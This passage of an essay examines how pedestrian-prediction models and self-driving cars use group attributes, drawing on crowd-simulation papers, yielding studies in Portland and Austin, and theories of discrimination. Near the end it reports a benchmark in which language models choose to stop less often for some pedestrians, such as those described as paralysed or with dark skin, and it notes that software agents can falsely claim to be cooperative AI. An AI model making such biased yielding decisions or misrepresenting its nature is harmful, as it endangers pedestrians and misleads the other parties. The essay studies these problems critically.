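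Averages also hide rare events. In the invented kerb example, 1 child in 100 steps out. If that child covers six metres in two seconds, a model that always predicts that children stay put will be wrong by six metres in that one case, which adds only six centimetres to its average final error. A safety engineer wants an age label largely to predict these rare cases, so a label could be valuable and still hardly change the published scores.

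### Three ways in for an attribute

The most direct way to use an attribute is to give it to the network as a label. *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) converts each class into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that the network learns during training, and attaches it to the encoded path. One network then handles every class and reuses the patterns they have in common.

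A designer can also train a separate model for each class. Wang, He and Zhou (2026) did this in *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* with bike-share trips in Jersey City, where riders over 65 made only 0.9% of the journeys. A simple statistical model trained on all riders overestimated the length of older riders' trips by 4.5% and the idle time between trips by 8.9%. A model trained only on older riders was more accurate on most measures. The study modeled whole journeys between docking stations, not movements over the next few seconds, and each "trajectory" joins trips on the same bicycle, regardless of who rode it. The experiment still shows that a model trained on everyone can misrepresent a small group.

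The third way needs no label, because a predictor given camera images of pedestrians can learn to use their height, clothing or skin tone without anyone deciding that it should. Removing a person's appearance from an image is harder than deleting a "sex" column from a dataset. A predictor that uses only positions avoids this problem, although walking speed is still a weak proxy for age.

A model that takes no attributes as input may still have one built in. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, built a simulated pedestrian that judges the distance of approaching cars imperfectly, reconsiders every 0.3 seconds, and can stop, walk, run or step back. They set its eye height at 1.6 metres, which is reasonable for an adult. A nine-year-old's eyes are about 40 centimetres lower, so the pedestrian in this simulator is effectively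 an adult.

### A simulated crowd with ages and phones

*Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit recent use of visible attributes. It labels 4,048 pedestrians in very high-resolution video of six public places, including a shopping district, a university campus and the entrance of a primary school. The labels cover age (child or adult), mobility mode (on foot, on a vehicle such as a bicycle, or carried or pushed in a stroller), whether an adult is accompanying a child, and phone use. The paper does not label race or sex, and wheelchair users have no separate category.

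Software proposed the labels, and four human annotators then checked every pedestrian. For age, the software flagged people whose head made up at least a fifth of their height, as young children's heads do, and used no facial features. It flagged an adult as possibly accompanying a child once the two had spent a total of five seconds within 1.2 metres of each other. The annotators kept a label if three of the four agreed on it, and otherwise discussed the case.

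The groups moved differently:

| Group | People | Speed while moving, m/s (mean ± standard deviation) | Median stop, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 2,477 | 1.09 ± 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Children | 530 | 0.90 ± 0.30 | 5.5 |
| Adults accompanying a child | 303 | 0.87 ± 0.26 | 5.0 |
| Phone users | 403 | 1.05 ± 0.40 | 7.6 |
| People on bicycles and similar vehicles | 168 | 2.85 ± 1.30 | 4.0 |

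The gap of 0.19 metres per second between children and adults is real but small compared with the spread within each group. If the speeds follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen child walks faster than a randomly chosen adult about a third of the time. Adults with a child walk at the child's pace, so the label "adult with a child" describes whom a person is with and stops applying when the two separate.

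Lee and colleagues used these data to build ACG, which generates artificial crowds for training and testing robots. ACG simulates new pedestrians on a given map rather than forecasting the next steps of real ones. It samples a starting point for each pedestrian, then a set of attributes that suits that location, then a destination. Finally, it computes the pedestrian's movements one step at a time.

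The attributes affect each step mainly through *attention*, a method by which a network decides how much weight to give each of its inputs, in this case each neighbour. The network computes a score for every neighbour and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In ACG the score is:

score = learned match between the two pedestrians + bias for relative position + bias for both sets of attributes and relative position

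Suppose a pedestrian has two neighbours with equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. If one is a child and the attribute bias adds 1 to that child's score, the child's weight rises to 0.73 and the other neighbour's falls to 0.27. A simulated adult can therefore react more to a child than to another adult standing in the same spot. The network also applies a very simple group-based prior by multiplying the length of each step by a factor that depends on the walker's own attributes.

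Lee and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing components of the model to measure what each contributes. When they removed the attribute-aware attention between pedestrians, the error in speeds and similar measures of movement rose from 0.343 to 0.350. When they also removed the component that matches attributes to places, that error fell to 0.333, slightly better than the full model, but the error in the mix of pedestrian types in each part of the scene rose from 0.064 to 0.086. The two components therefore seem to help the generator much more with which types of pedestrians appear where than with how they move. The attribute labels still set destinations and step lengths throughout, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

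Cyclists in the crowds ACG generates average 2.06 metres per second, close to the true average of 2.23, while those from an earlier generator, CrowdES, averaged 0.39. ACG is less accurate for children. Its generated children averaged 0.79 metres per second and those from CrowdES 0.82, compared with 0.58 for real children. The averages for children apparently include time spent standing.

Lee and colleagues then trained four existing robot-navigation programs in crowds from either ACG or CrowdES and tested them in unfamiliar scenes with each kind of crowd. Training in ACG's crowds led to fewer collisions in all eight comparisons. For RGL, it reduced the share of runs with a collision from 5.1% to 2.1% in tests with CrowdES crowds, and from 12.7% to 7.4% in tests with ACG crowds. For CrowdNav++, it reduced that share from 24.5% to 15.7% in tests with ACG crowds, but in tests with CrowdES crowds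 the program also reached its goal less often, in 55.3% of runs instead of 61.1%.

The gains did not consistently go to the people the labels single out. For children, collisions per 100 encounters fell for three programs but rose for the fourth, from 0.60 to 0.79. For adults accompanying a child, they fell for only one of the four. (All the programs already hit children less than half as often per encounter as other adults.) ACG also differs from CrowdES in more than its attributes, so the attributes may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the experiment suggests that group information can make a training crowd more varied. This use raises fewer objections than most because the robot doesn't have to classify anyone it meets on a real pavement.

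### How quickly a label loses its value

In the weighted mean that economists used for job applicants, the group average gets the weight not given to the individual measurement. That weight is small for a person whom a vehicle is already tracking. Adult speeds in Lee and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 0.34 metres per second, or a variance of 0.1156. If a vehicle measures speed to within 0.1, a variance of 0.01, the adult average gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ (0.1156 + 0.01), or about 8%. Replacing the adult average with the child average, which is 0.19 lower, then shifts the estimate by about 0.015 metres per second, or less than eight centimetres over five seconds of walking. With no measurement, the same change would shift the prediction by 95 centimetres.

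The measurement gets there fast. Suppose that a tracker is as accurate as the Aachen drones and works out speed from just two positions, each with an error of 10 centimetres. The longer the interval between them, the better the estimate:

| Time between the two positions | Speed error, m/s | Weight on group average | Effect of the label, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.41 | 95% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 s | 0.28 | 41% | 0.08 |
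| 1 s | 0.14 | 15% | 0.03 |
| 1.4 s | 0.10 | 8% | 0.015 |
| 3 s | 0.05 | 2% | 0.004 |

A sensor on a moving car may be less accurate than one on a drone, though a real tracker would also use all the frames in between. Either way, the label is mostly useful in the first second.

The 0.19 figure exaggerates the effect of age. In the shopping district, children walked at 0.91 metres per second and adults at 1.14. Outside the primary school, children walked at 0.89 and adults at 0.91. In an open commercial plaza, children were very slightly faster. The direction of the difference is the same in most places, but its size varies considerably. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the pattern when they call the differences between groups consistent across scenes. Most of the adults in the dataset were in the shopping district, where adults walked quickly, while the largest group of children was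 at the school, where everyone walked slowly. Reweighting the adults to match the children's distribution across the six places lowers the adult average from 1.09 to about 0.97 and shrinks the gap from 0.19 to about 0.07. More than half of the apparent effect of age therefore comes from where the children were, so a vehicle that can use its location needs the age label even less.

Movement patterns also differ between countries. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam and Gangisetty, 2025) tested existing predictors in Indian traffic and found that their performance at predicting whether people would cross dropped by up to 15%. A group average learned in one city is unlikely to be safer to use elsewhere than the rest of the model.

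None of this arithmetic helps with someone who is standing still. A measured speed of zero is accurate but barely helps predict how fast the person will cross, so the group average keeps nearly all its weight. At 0.90 metres per second, a child needs 7.8 seconds to cross a seven-metre road. An adult needs 6.4 seconds at the overall adult average, or 7.2 at the reweighted one. Whether the person will step out at all matters more, but Jayaraman and colleagues observe that models based on posture and movement are poor at predicting the change from standing to walking. The speeds in the new dataset cannot be used to predict this either, because a child's average pace does not show how often children dart.

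A person who has just come into view is a similar case. After half a second of tracking, the label still has about 40% of the weight, and a car at 17 mph has travelled 3.8 metres.

A vehicle has no path or label for somebody hidden behind a parked car, so it can rely only on an expectation about who tends to be there. ACG includes a component that estimates which kinds of pedestrian appear at each point on a map. The component would need far more than six scenes to be useful to a vehicle, but such an estimate would have been more relevant in the case of the girl in Santa Monica than any knowledge of how fast nine-year-olds walk.

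### What happens when researchers add labels

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of age and sex, in *Sparse Pedestrian Character Learning for Trajectory Prediction*. Their network took half a second of each pedestrian's movement, filmed from a car, and predicted the next second and a half. They added one type of label at a time on two public datasets, PIE and JAAD. De Almeida and colleagues ran a similar test with work roles in a mock industrial site, such as carrying a box or visiting in a group, and with road-user classes on the Stanford campus. In the rows for those two settings, the network is a transformer.

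| Label added | Dataset | Average error without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | PIE | 85 squared pixels | 75 |
| Sex | PIE | 85 squared pixels | 76 |
| Age | JAAD | 177 squared pixels | 168 |
| Sex | JAAD | 177 squared pixels | 202 |
| Work role | Industrial site | 0.72 metres | 0.67 |
| Road-user class (results for pedestrians) | Stanford campus | 18.99 pixels | 19.00 |

Dong and colleagues measured squared distances, which makes the changes look larger than they are. In unsquared distance, the age label improved predictions on PIE by about 6%, and the sex label made predictions on JAAD about 7% worse. A label helps on one set of streets and hurts on another, which suggests that the network was learning chance patterns in the data rather than something general about how women walk. JAAD also provides little evidence about the effect of sex, because three quarters of its pedestrians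 had no such labels and were entered as "unknown". The published figures have no margins of error.

On PIE, labels for a person's behaviour helped less than labels for age or sex. Labelling whether the person was walking or standing cut the error to 79, labelling hand gestures cut it to 80, and labelling whether the person was looking didn't help at all. On JAAD, walking or standing was the most useful of the five labels. Dong and colleagues concluded that a network should learn which labels to ignore, and theirs switches off any label whose learned importance falls below a threshold. In the examples they show from JAAD, it dropped some of the sex and age labels. They designed it to improve accuracy, but dropping those labels might also help protect privacy.

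Work roles helped more consistently, improving predictions with all five methods that de Almeida and colleagues tried, presumably because a role indicates what someone is there to do. The gain was smallest for visitors walking in groups, whose movements had the least structure. Some of the information in a role can also be observed from what the person is doing. *THÖR-MAGNI Act* (2024), which uses data from the same site, reports that labels for a person's current activity improve predictions considerably, and that adding the role improves them further.

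On the Stanford campus data, labelling people as pedestrians did not improve the network's predictions, probably because it had already tracked each person for 3.2 seconds. *Trajectory Prediction using Generative Adversarial Network in Multi-Class Scenarios* (2021) also found no overall improvement from class labels on the Stanford data, and suggests that the few carts and buses may have acted as noise. *Multiclass-SGCN* (2022) reports that labels helped its model, but by far the largest gain, a 43% cut in average error, came from a component that learns which neighbours each road user responds to.

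*Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also reports a larger improvement from neighbours' paths than from personal details. A model that used only a person's own past path had an average error of 1.35. Adding further cues about that person reduced the error to 1.30, while adding the paths of people nearby reduced it to 1.02. An engineer with limited time should probably add neighbours' paths first.

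Disability is nearly absent from these experiments. *DiVR* (2024), a study of people walking through virtual-reality scenes, includes a low-vision condition. In that condition, the model's average error was 0.673 without gaze data and 0.659 without scene data, so gaze mattered about as much as the scene. In the other conditions, the scene mattered more. This is a reason to test predictors separately on people who see or move differently, because a cue that is secondary for most pedestrians may be the main one for some.

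### Estimating the person's own disposition

A label such as "young man" often serves as a stand-in for something like impatience. A system can try to estimate the impatience directly. In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues did this for drivers in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, using a measure from social psychology called *social value orientation*. It is an angle φ that describes how a person trades off their own interests against someone else's:

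value of an outcome = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

A driver at 0 degrees cares only about their own progress, one at 45 degrees gives equal weight to their own and the other person's, and one at 90 degrees cares only about the other person's. The software estimates the angle that best explains how a driver has been moving, then uses it to predict what they will do next. For instance, if a driver eases off as another car signals to merge, the estimated angle rises, and the software predicts that they will let the car in. With this method, Schwarting and colleagues reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

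Later work on pedestrians has found something comparable in the gaps that people turn down. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, assume that people judge danger by how fast an approaching car grows in their field of view:

rate of growth = *w* × *v* ÷ (*Z*² + *w*² ÷ 4)

Here *w* is the car's width, *v* its speed and *Z* its distance. A car 1.95 metres wide looms at about 0.01 radians per second when it is 40 metres away at 30 km/h, and also when it is 57 metres away at 60 km/h. By this measure the two look equally threatening, although the fast car would arrive in 3.4 seconds and the slow one in 4.8. Tian and colleagues add a rule that pedestrians are reluctant to accept a gap that looks at least as dangerous as one they have already refused, and a second rule that they wait for a safer gap if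 they can see one coming. Together, these rules significantly improved the model's predictions. Each car that a woman lets pass therefore gives the software a little evidence about her own limit, without requiring an assumption about women in general.

The time a pedestrian has spent waiting can be ambiguous evidence. Wang, Ebel and colleagues built their simulated pedestrian to grow impatient and accept smaller gaps the longer it waits, as some studies of real people have found. Tian and colleagues cite other studies in which people who had waited were more cautious. Both findings can be true, because waiting may make each person bolder while the people still at the kerb after a minute are mostly the timid ones. A system that confuses these two effects will mispredict the pedestrians it has watched the longest.

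Jayaraman and colleagues predicted pedestrian crossings without group cues. They put 30 people in virtual reality and recorded 508 gaps that participants accepted and 1,195 that they rejected. The model's inputs included the car's distance and speed, the time spent waiting, and the share of the last second spent looking at the cars. Gaze was the least important input. An older model they cite included age and sex, but their own model could have learned little about age from this sample, because the participants' mean age was 22.5 years, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

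Methods of this kind need some observed behaviour, so when a system first sees an agent, it must start from an assumption about φ or the smallest acceptable gap. A designer could make that assumption depend on a group cue, but using the same cautious assumption for everyone seems preferable where the system will have a second or two to correct it.

### Vehicles and artificial agents

The objections to labelling people don't apply to labelling vehicles by type, because a vehicle's type indicates physical limits on how sharply it can turn and how quickly it can stop, whatever the driver intends. The Aachen study includes vehicles' dimensions in its model along with their position, speed and heading, and the dimensions already partly distinguish a bus from a car. But adding a type label doesn't guarantee better predictions. On the Stanford data, it improved de Almeida and colleagues' predictions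 for cyclists with four of their five methods, but by 2% at most.

"Self-driving" is a much vaguer type, because it describes who is in control and not what the car can do. Pedestrians may use it as a group cue and expect an automated car to stop for them. According to Jayaraman and colleagues, experiments have given conflicting results on whether people cross differently in front of such cars. The label would also cover cars that behave very differently. In Jayaraman and colleagues' virtual street, the defensive automated car began to react to a pedestrian 50 metres away, and the aggressive one at 10 metres.

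Software agents have no size or gait, so others may know their type only from a description. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, a 2025 paper, Kyung-Hoon Kim had 28 language models play a game in which the winner is whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. Kim told the models that their opponents were humans, other AI models or models like themselves. Of the 28, 21 clearly chose lower numbers against AI than against humans. They had no evidence about individual opponents, so they relied on the label alone, as a trajectory model does for a pedestrian who has not yet moved.

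The cues differ greatly in what they stand for and in how far a system can rely on them:

| Cue | What it stands for | How easily someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Small body, large head for its height | Childhood, and so pace and judgement | Hard, though a system may misjudge a short adult or a tall child |
| Child alongside an adult | A shared pace | Easy, by walking close to a child |
| Phone in hand | Divided attention | Very easy, but with little to gain |
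| Bicycle or motorcycle | A higher range of speeds | Hard once it is moving |
| Length and width of a vehicle | Limits on turning and braking | Hard |
| "Self-driving" sign or roof sensors | Driving software of unknown quality | Easy, with a sticker or an empty casing |
| Text that declares an agent to be an AI | Whatever the other agent has learned to expect of AI | Free of charge |

Agents are likely to fake a label when it affects how others behave. If automated cars gave more room to vehicles marked "learner driver", some experienced drivers would buy the sign. A software agent that gets better terms by claiming to be a cooperative model can easily make that claim. Unless the other side can verify it, for example through a cryptographic signature from the developer, the claim deserves far less weight than the agent's behavior so far.

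## Drivers who yield less to some pedestrians, and models that learn from them

A trajectory model estimates where a pedestrian will go, but a self-driving car must also decide whether to *yield*, which means slowing or stopping to let the pedestrian go first. Human drivers yield often, so recordings of them are a natural source of training data. Field studies in two American cities suggest that drivers yield less readily to some groups than to others, and a system that copies them may learn to do the same.

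### Staged crossings in Portland

In the autumn of 2013, three Black and three White men in their twenties took turns trying to cross a one-way street in Portland, Oregon, at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights. They had similar builds and wore the same outfit. Each man stepped up to the kerb when approaching cars were about 90 metres away, turned toward them and stayed on the pavement until a driver yielded. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) reported that the White men waited 7.4 seconds on average and the Black men 9.8 seconds, or 32% longer. On average, about one car passed a White man before another yielded, compared with two for a Black man.

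Oregon required drivers to stop only once a pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk, so these drivers broke no law and the experiment measured courtesy. The first car stopped for White men in 56% of trials and for Black men in 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger among the cars behind. Two or more cars passed in 45% of trials with Black men and 22% of trials with White men. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw the car ahead pass a Black pedestrian may have felt free to do the same.

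The study used only six pedestrians, and its significance tests treated their 88 crossings as independent. But one man may have stood a little further back, or made less eye contact, every time he crossed. There are only 20 ways to choose three men from six, so even if all three Black men had longer average waits than all three White men, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

A follow-up found a weaker pattern. Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, ran similar trials at another Portland junction, with women as well as men, before and after the city marked a crosswalk there. Before the change, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, with no clear difference between the groups. Afterwards, the first car stopped in 59% of White pedestrians' trials and 49% of Black pedestrians'. But the average waits hardly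 differed (7.8 seconds for White men and 8.6 for Black men), so the 32% gap did not reappear. Drivers did stop closer to Black pedestrians, overshooting the painted stop line in 71% of Black men's trials and 48% of White men's. Only one Black woman took part in the second round, so that round provides little evidence about how drivers treat Black women.

The new crosswalk created a racial gap, but it also led drivers to stop far more often for Black pedestrians. Before, the first car had stopped for them in only 2% of trials, and drivers treated pedestrians more equally only because they stopped for almost nobody. Kahn and colleagues think the gap arose because drivers still saw stopping as optional, and they recommend flashing lights and other measures that make it feel compulsory.

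### Over 1,000 hours of video in Austin

*Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues at the University of Texas, studied ordinary pedestrians instead of actors. The team filmed two junctions in Austin for 1,296 hours between April and June 2024 and recorded 20,995 crossings, including 3,124 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle interacted. Both junctions have slip lanes, where cars turning right bypass the traffic lights and signs tell drivers to stop or yield for pedestrians. Unlike the drivers in Portland, these drivers often had a legal duty to yield.

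Research assistants judged each pedestrian's sex, age and skin tone from the video. They also noted visible signs of homelessness, such as a shopping cart used to carry belongings. After discarding incomplete records, the team analysed 17,251 crossings and 2,767 interactions. The last column of this table comes from a statistical model that holds other recorded factors constant, including whether the pedestrian was crossing against the rules:

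| Pedestrians | Crossed against the rules | Drivers failed to yield | Extra risk of a failure, other factors equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.2% | 12.0% | Baseline |
| Men | 9.1% | 14.0% | 22% |
| Light skin | 8.2% | 12.5% | Baseline |
| Medium skin | 5.8% | 16.2% | 22% |
| Dark skin | 11.5% | 16.9% | 22% |
| No signs of homelessness | 7.9% | 12.7% | Baseline |
| Signs of homelessness | 21.1% | 39.7% | 113% |
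| Young adults | 8.0% | 11.5% | Baseline |
| People over 40 | 9.0% | 23.2% | 85% |

Some of these estimates are fragile. The figure for people who looked homeless rests on about 58 interactions, and the driver failed to yield in 23 of them. The estimates for sex and skin tone only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and the model gives medium and dark skin a single shared estimate. The model also has no variable for the junction, although one junction is on a university campus and the other is beside a highway. If people who looked homeless were more common beside the highway, and drivers there yielded less to everyone, location would explain part of the gap. The team also did not record gestures or walking speed, and both could affect whether a driver stops.

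If the gaps are real, they are hard to explain as caution. Men, people with dark skin and people who looked homeless all crossed against the rules more often than their comparison groups. Under the braking rule from the kerb example, a driver who thinks someone is more likely to step out should brake on weaker evidence. A safety-minded driver who knew these figures would therefore have taken more care around these pedestrians, as Waymo says its cars do around children, but drivers in Austin took less care around them.

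People with medium skin crossed against the rules less often than people with light skin, but drivers still yielded to them less. So the drivers don't seem to have been punishing groups in proportion to their rule-breaking.

### Dislike, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs

Economists usually trace unequal treatment to one of two sources. One is *taste-based* discrimination, described by Gary Becker in 1957, in which employers and sellers dislike dealing with a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. The other is *statistical* discrimination, which in Phelps's model rests on a true group average. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that economists have neglected a third source, mistaken beliefs about a group.

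Dislike most easily explains the Austin results. A driver may drive on despite realising that a man with a shopping cart could step out, because the man's time or safety matters less to that driver. Chandra Bhat, who leads the Texas project, takes this view in *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025), an article published by the university: "Implicitly, some lives seem to be valued less." "Dislike" may be too strong a word. Both Portland teams suspect that the drivers acted on attitudes they were unaware of, though neither team measured attitudes.

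Accurate beliefs about who steps out would lead drivers to yield more, not less. But a driver may be predicting something else, such as how long the stop will last. Older people tend to walk more slowly, and Haddad and colleagues suggest that drivers lose patience with them. That driver could be right about the group average and still be using it to save a few seconds by making the pedestrian wait, which is a burdening use. This explanation fits the Portland men poorly, because they were all young and crossed at a normal pace.

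Mistaken beliefs could also produce the pattern. A driver might wrongly think that Black men at the kerb are less likely than other people to step out. From the outside, this driver looks just like one who cares less about Black men. In the kerb example, a driver needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 to brake for an adult. A driver who wrongly thinks a Black man is half as likely to step out needs a ratio of about 20. So does a driver who knows the true rate but counts an injury to him as half as bad, since that doubles the braking threshold from 1% to 2%. Both drivers would therefore brake at the same moment.

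Bohren and colleagues proved a general version of this for hiring. Many combinations of preferences and beliefs lead to exactly the same decisions, and they call each such set of combinations an *isodiscrimination curve*. Knowing the true group averages is not enough to tell the combinations apart. Researchers who find that two groups perform equally well but are treated unequally often conclude that the cause is dislike, but this is safe to conclude only if the decision-makers knew that the groups performed equally well. Of 105 empirical papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, only seven tested for mistaken beliefs.

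They then ran an experiment to show how much this can matter. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 profiles of these workers and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles listed details such as country, sex and age, but not how well the worker had done. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done at least as well. When asked what scores they expected, employers predicted that Americans would do much worse. This mistake explained most of the gap, which the usual reasoning would have attributed to prejudice against Americans. After seeing the true averages, employers changed their offers in the right direction.

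Nobody asked the drivers in Portland or Austin what they expected pedestrians to do, so the cause of their behaviour is still unknown. Researchers could investigate it in a driving simulator by asking drivers how likely each pedestrian is to step out, telling them the true rates and seeing whether they then yield differently. The results would affect the choice of remedy, because accurate information can correct drivers' mistaken expectations but may not change how they behave if they are indifferent to some pedestrians.

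### When a belief makes itself true

In 1993 Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published the standard model of Arrow's idea that an expectation about a group can be self-fulfilling. In the model, workers decide whether to pay for training. Employers see the result of an imperfect test, but not who has trained, and decide whom to put in a skilled job.

Suppose that 90% of trained workers and 30% of untrained workers pass a test, and that employers give the skilled job to anyone who is more likely than not to be trained. If employers believe that half of a group has trained, they will think a worker from that group who passes is 75% likely to be trained, so everyone who passes gets the job. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 30% to 90%. If the job is worth an extra $10,000, training is worth $6,000. If training costs less than that for half of the workers, that half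 will train, and the employers' belief will be correct.

Suppose that employers believe only a tenth of another group has trained. A pass raises the probability to just 25%, so nobody from this group gets the job. Training then brings no reward, so only the tenth who would have trained anyway do so. The employers' belief is again correct, and their figures would confirm it, although the two groups started out identical. No employer could change the situation alone.

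A similar loop might exist on the road. Drivers yield less to a group, its members wait longer, some lose patience and cross dangerously, and drivers conclude that the group is reckless. The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Drivers yield less to the group | Found in Portland and Austin, with the weaknesses described above |
| Its members wait longer | 32% longer in one Portland experiment, no clear difference in the other |
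| Longer waits lead to riskier crossing | Goddard and colleagues suggest it but did not measure it, and other studies of waiting disagree |
| Riskier crossing makes drivers yield less to the whole group | Not tested |

Haddad and colleagues' data give two reasons to doubt the third step. Only 8% of the crossings that broke the rules involved a vehicle, compared with 17% of the others, so most rule-breakers were apparently crossing when no driver was refusing to yield to them. People with medium skin also broke the rules less often than people with light skin, even though drivers yielded to them less. Impatience may still matter for some people. In Kahn and colleagues' discussion group with Black residents of Portland, one participant described giving in and running across to get out of drivers' way. To explain Black pedestrians' rule-breaking, Haddad and colleagues mention instead that people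 whom the police often stop for jaywalking may avoid marked crossings.

The last step also doesn't follow logically, because a driver who thinks a group is reckless has a safety reason to yield to it more, which would shorten the waits and break the loop. The loop continues only if drivers instead resent the supposed recklessness and yield less. Drivers in Austin did fail to yield to 35% of people crossing against the rules, compared with 12% of others, but they may have had less time to react to the rule-breakers.

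A belief that the group will *wait* sustains itself more easily. Drivers who expect Black pedestrians to stay on the kerb don't stop for them. The pedestrians see that the cars aren't stopping and stay on the kerb, as the drivers expected, without anyone becoming impatient or breaking a rule. Nobody has tested this version either, but it needs fewer assumptions and matches what happened in the first Portland experiment, where the men had instructions to wait.

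In Coate and Loury's model, requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate can break the loop, but it can also fail because a lower standard may reduce workers' incentive to train. Making drivers yield equally seems less likely to backfire, although pedestrians who are sure cars will stop may look less carefully before stepping out.

### What a car learns by copying drivers

In *imitation learning*, engineers train a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes. When the choice is whether to stop, the network's best output is the share of recorded drivers who stopped in similar scenes. This share depends partly on how pedestrians move and partly on how drivers chose to treat them, and training does not separate the two. If drivers stopped less often for people with dark skin, and skin tone is visible in the images, a network that uses skin tone will match the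 recordings better than one that ignores it.

Wolman reports that Bhat expects a car trained on the Austin video to yield less to men, people with darker skin and people who look homeless. The team has not trained such a car. The prediction follows from the method, but how far it would hold depends on how the car turns the network's output into an action.

Drivers in the data failed to yield to 16.9% of pedestrians with dark skin and 12.5% of those with light skin. A car that stopped at random with the same probabilities would reproduce that gap. A car that always took the most common action would stop for both groups, because most drivers did, and the gap would disappear. But the same rule can also turn a modest gap into a total one. According to the published coefficients, the chance that the driver of a private car fails to yield to a young White man crossing alone and against the rules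 in the afternoon is about 28% if the man shows no signs of homelessness and about 51% if he does. A car that copied the majority would always stop for him in the first case and never in the second. The 51% is a rough estimate based on few cases, but any system that turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can exaggerate a difference in this way.

A model trained only on pedestrians' movements, with drivers' actions left out, can still learn the effects of drivers' behaviour, because pedestrians respond to drivers. In the first Portland experiment, Black men stood at the kerb for 9.8 seconds and White men for 7.4. If each man had been equally likely to set off at any moment of his wait, his chance of doing so within the next two seconds would have been about 18% for a Black man and 24% for a White man. A trajectory model trained on such crossings could correctly predict that Black pedestrians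 are less likely to enter the road soon. A car that used this prediction would be less likely to slow down, so the next Black pedestrian would also wait longer.

Before training, engineers could delete recordings in which a driver broke the law by failing to yield. This would remove some bad examples in Austin but none in Portland, where the drivers who passed the waiting men were acting legally.

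### Language models that decide whether to stop

Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, hoping that the models' broad knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data. These models learn mostly from text and images collected for other purposes, so they could pick up stereotypes about people without ever imitating a driver. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairYield, a benchmark for detecting such effects that starts from 23,812 street images, each with one labelled pedestrian.

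To test models that read only text, the team selected images in which the pedestrian was close to the car and began to cross in the next frame. They used a model to describe each scene, removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, and discarded descriptions that revealed the need to stop, which left 3,157 scenarios. They then added a characteristic, such as the pedestrian's religion or a disability, and asked the models whether the car should stop. In this paired test, only the added words changed, so any difference in the answers must come from them.

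Researchers cannot easily change a person's skin tone in a photograph and leave everything else alone, so the test for models that process images is less direct. The team first asked each model whether the pedestrian intended to cross, and whether the car needed to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. They kept the images for which the model answered yes to both. They then asked separately whether the car should stop and what sex, skin tone and so on the pedestrian appeared to have, and compared the answers. The main results are these:

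| Model | Typical (median) share of scenes in which it chose to stop | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (text) | About 70% | 10% for "paralysed" pedestrians; 61% for women, 92% when the text gave no sex |
| Llama-3.1 (text) | Nearly 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for all other disability labels |
| Mistral (text) | Nearly 100% | Lower for several disability and age labels; 98% for women, 97% for men |
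| GPT-4o (text) | Nearly 100% | Mostly insignificant; about half a percentage point between some religions |
| Qwen-3-VL (images) | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX (images) | 15% | 20% for Black pedestrians, 10% for White |
| Qwen-2.5-VL (images) | 8% | 7% for "fair white" skin, 6% for brown, 0% for dark |
| LLaVA-NeXT (images) | 1% | 50% for "Indian" pedestrians, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

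The 10% figure for "paralysed" is the most alarming, but describing a paralysed person as about to walk across the road is close to a contradiction, and the model may have interpreted the description as meaning that the person could not be about to cross. That can't fully explain the results, because Qwen-3 also chose to stop unusually rarely for pedestrians described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD. Neither condition prevents anyone from stepping into the road, and ADHD is, if anything, a reason to expect a sudden step. As with the drivers in Austin, an accurate group-based prior would have been a reason to take more care.

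The title of the paper suggests that models inherit their biases from human drivers, but the evidence for that is mixed. Qwen-2.5-VL's results for skin tone resemble the findings in Portland and Austin, although "medium" skin came below brown, so there was no smooth gradient. Other results differ from what studies of drivers found. Most studies that Haddad and colleagues reviewed found that drivers yield more to women, whereas Qwen-3 chose to stop for women least. SPHINX chose to stop for Black pedestrians twice as often as for White ones. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian with a cane, and Haddad and colleagues cite an English study that found no difference for people with wheelchairs or walking sticks. A model that had learned from such drivers would not neglect paralysed people in particular. The results show more clearly that models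 treat groups differently, each in its own way, than that they copy drivers. This is still a concern, because an engineer could not predict a new model's bias from what is known about people.

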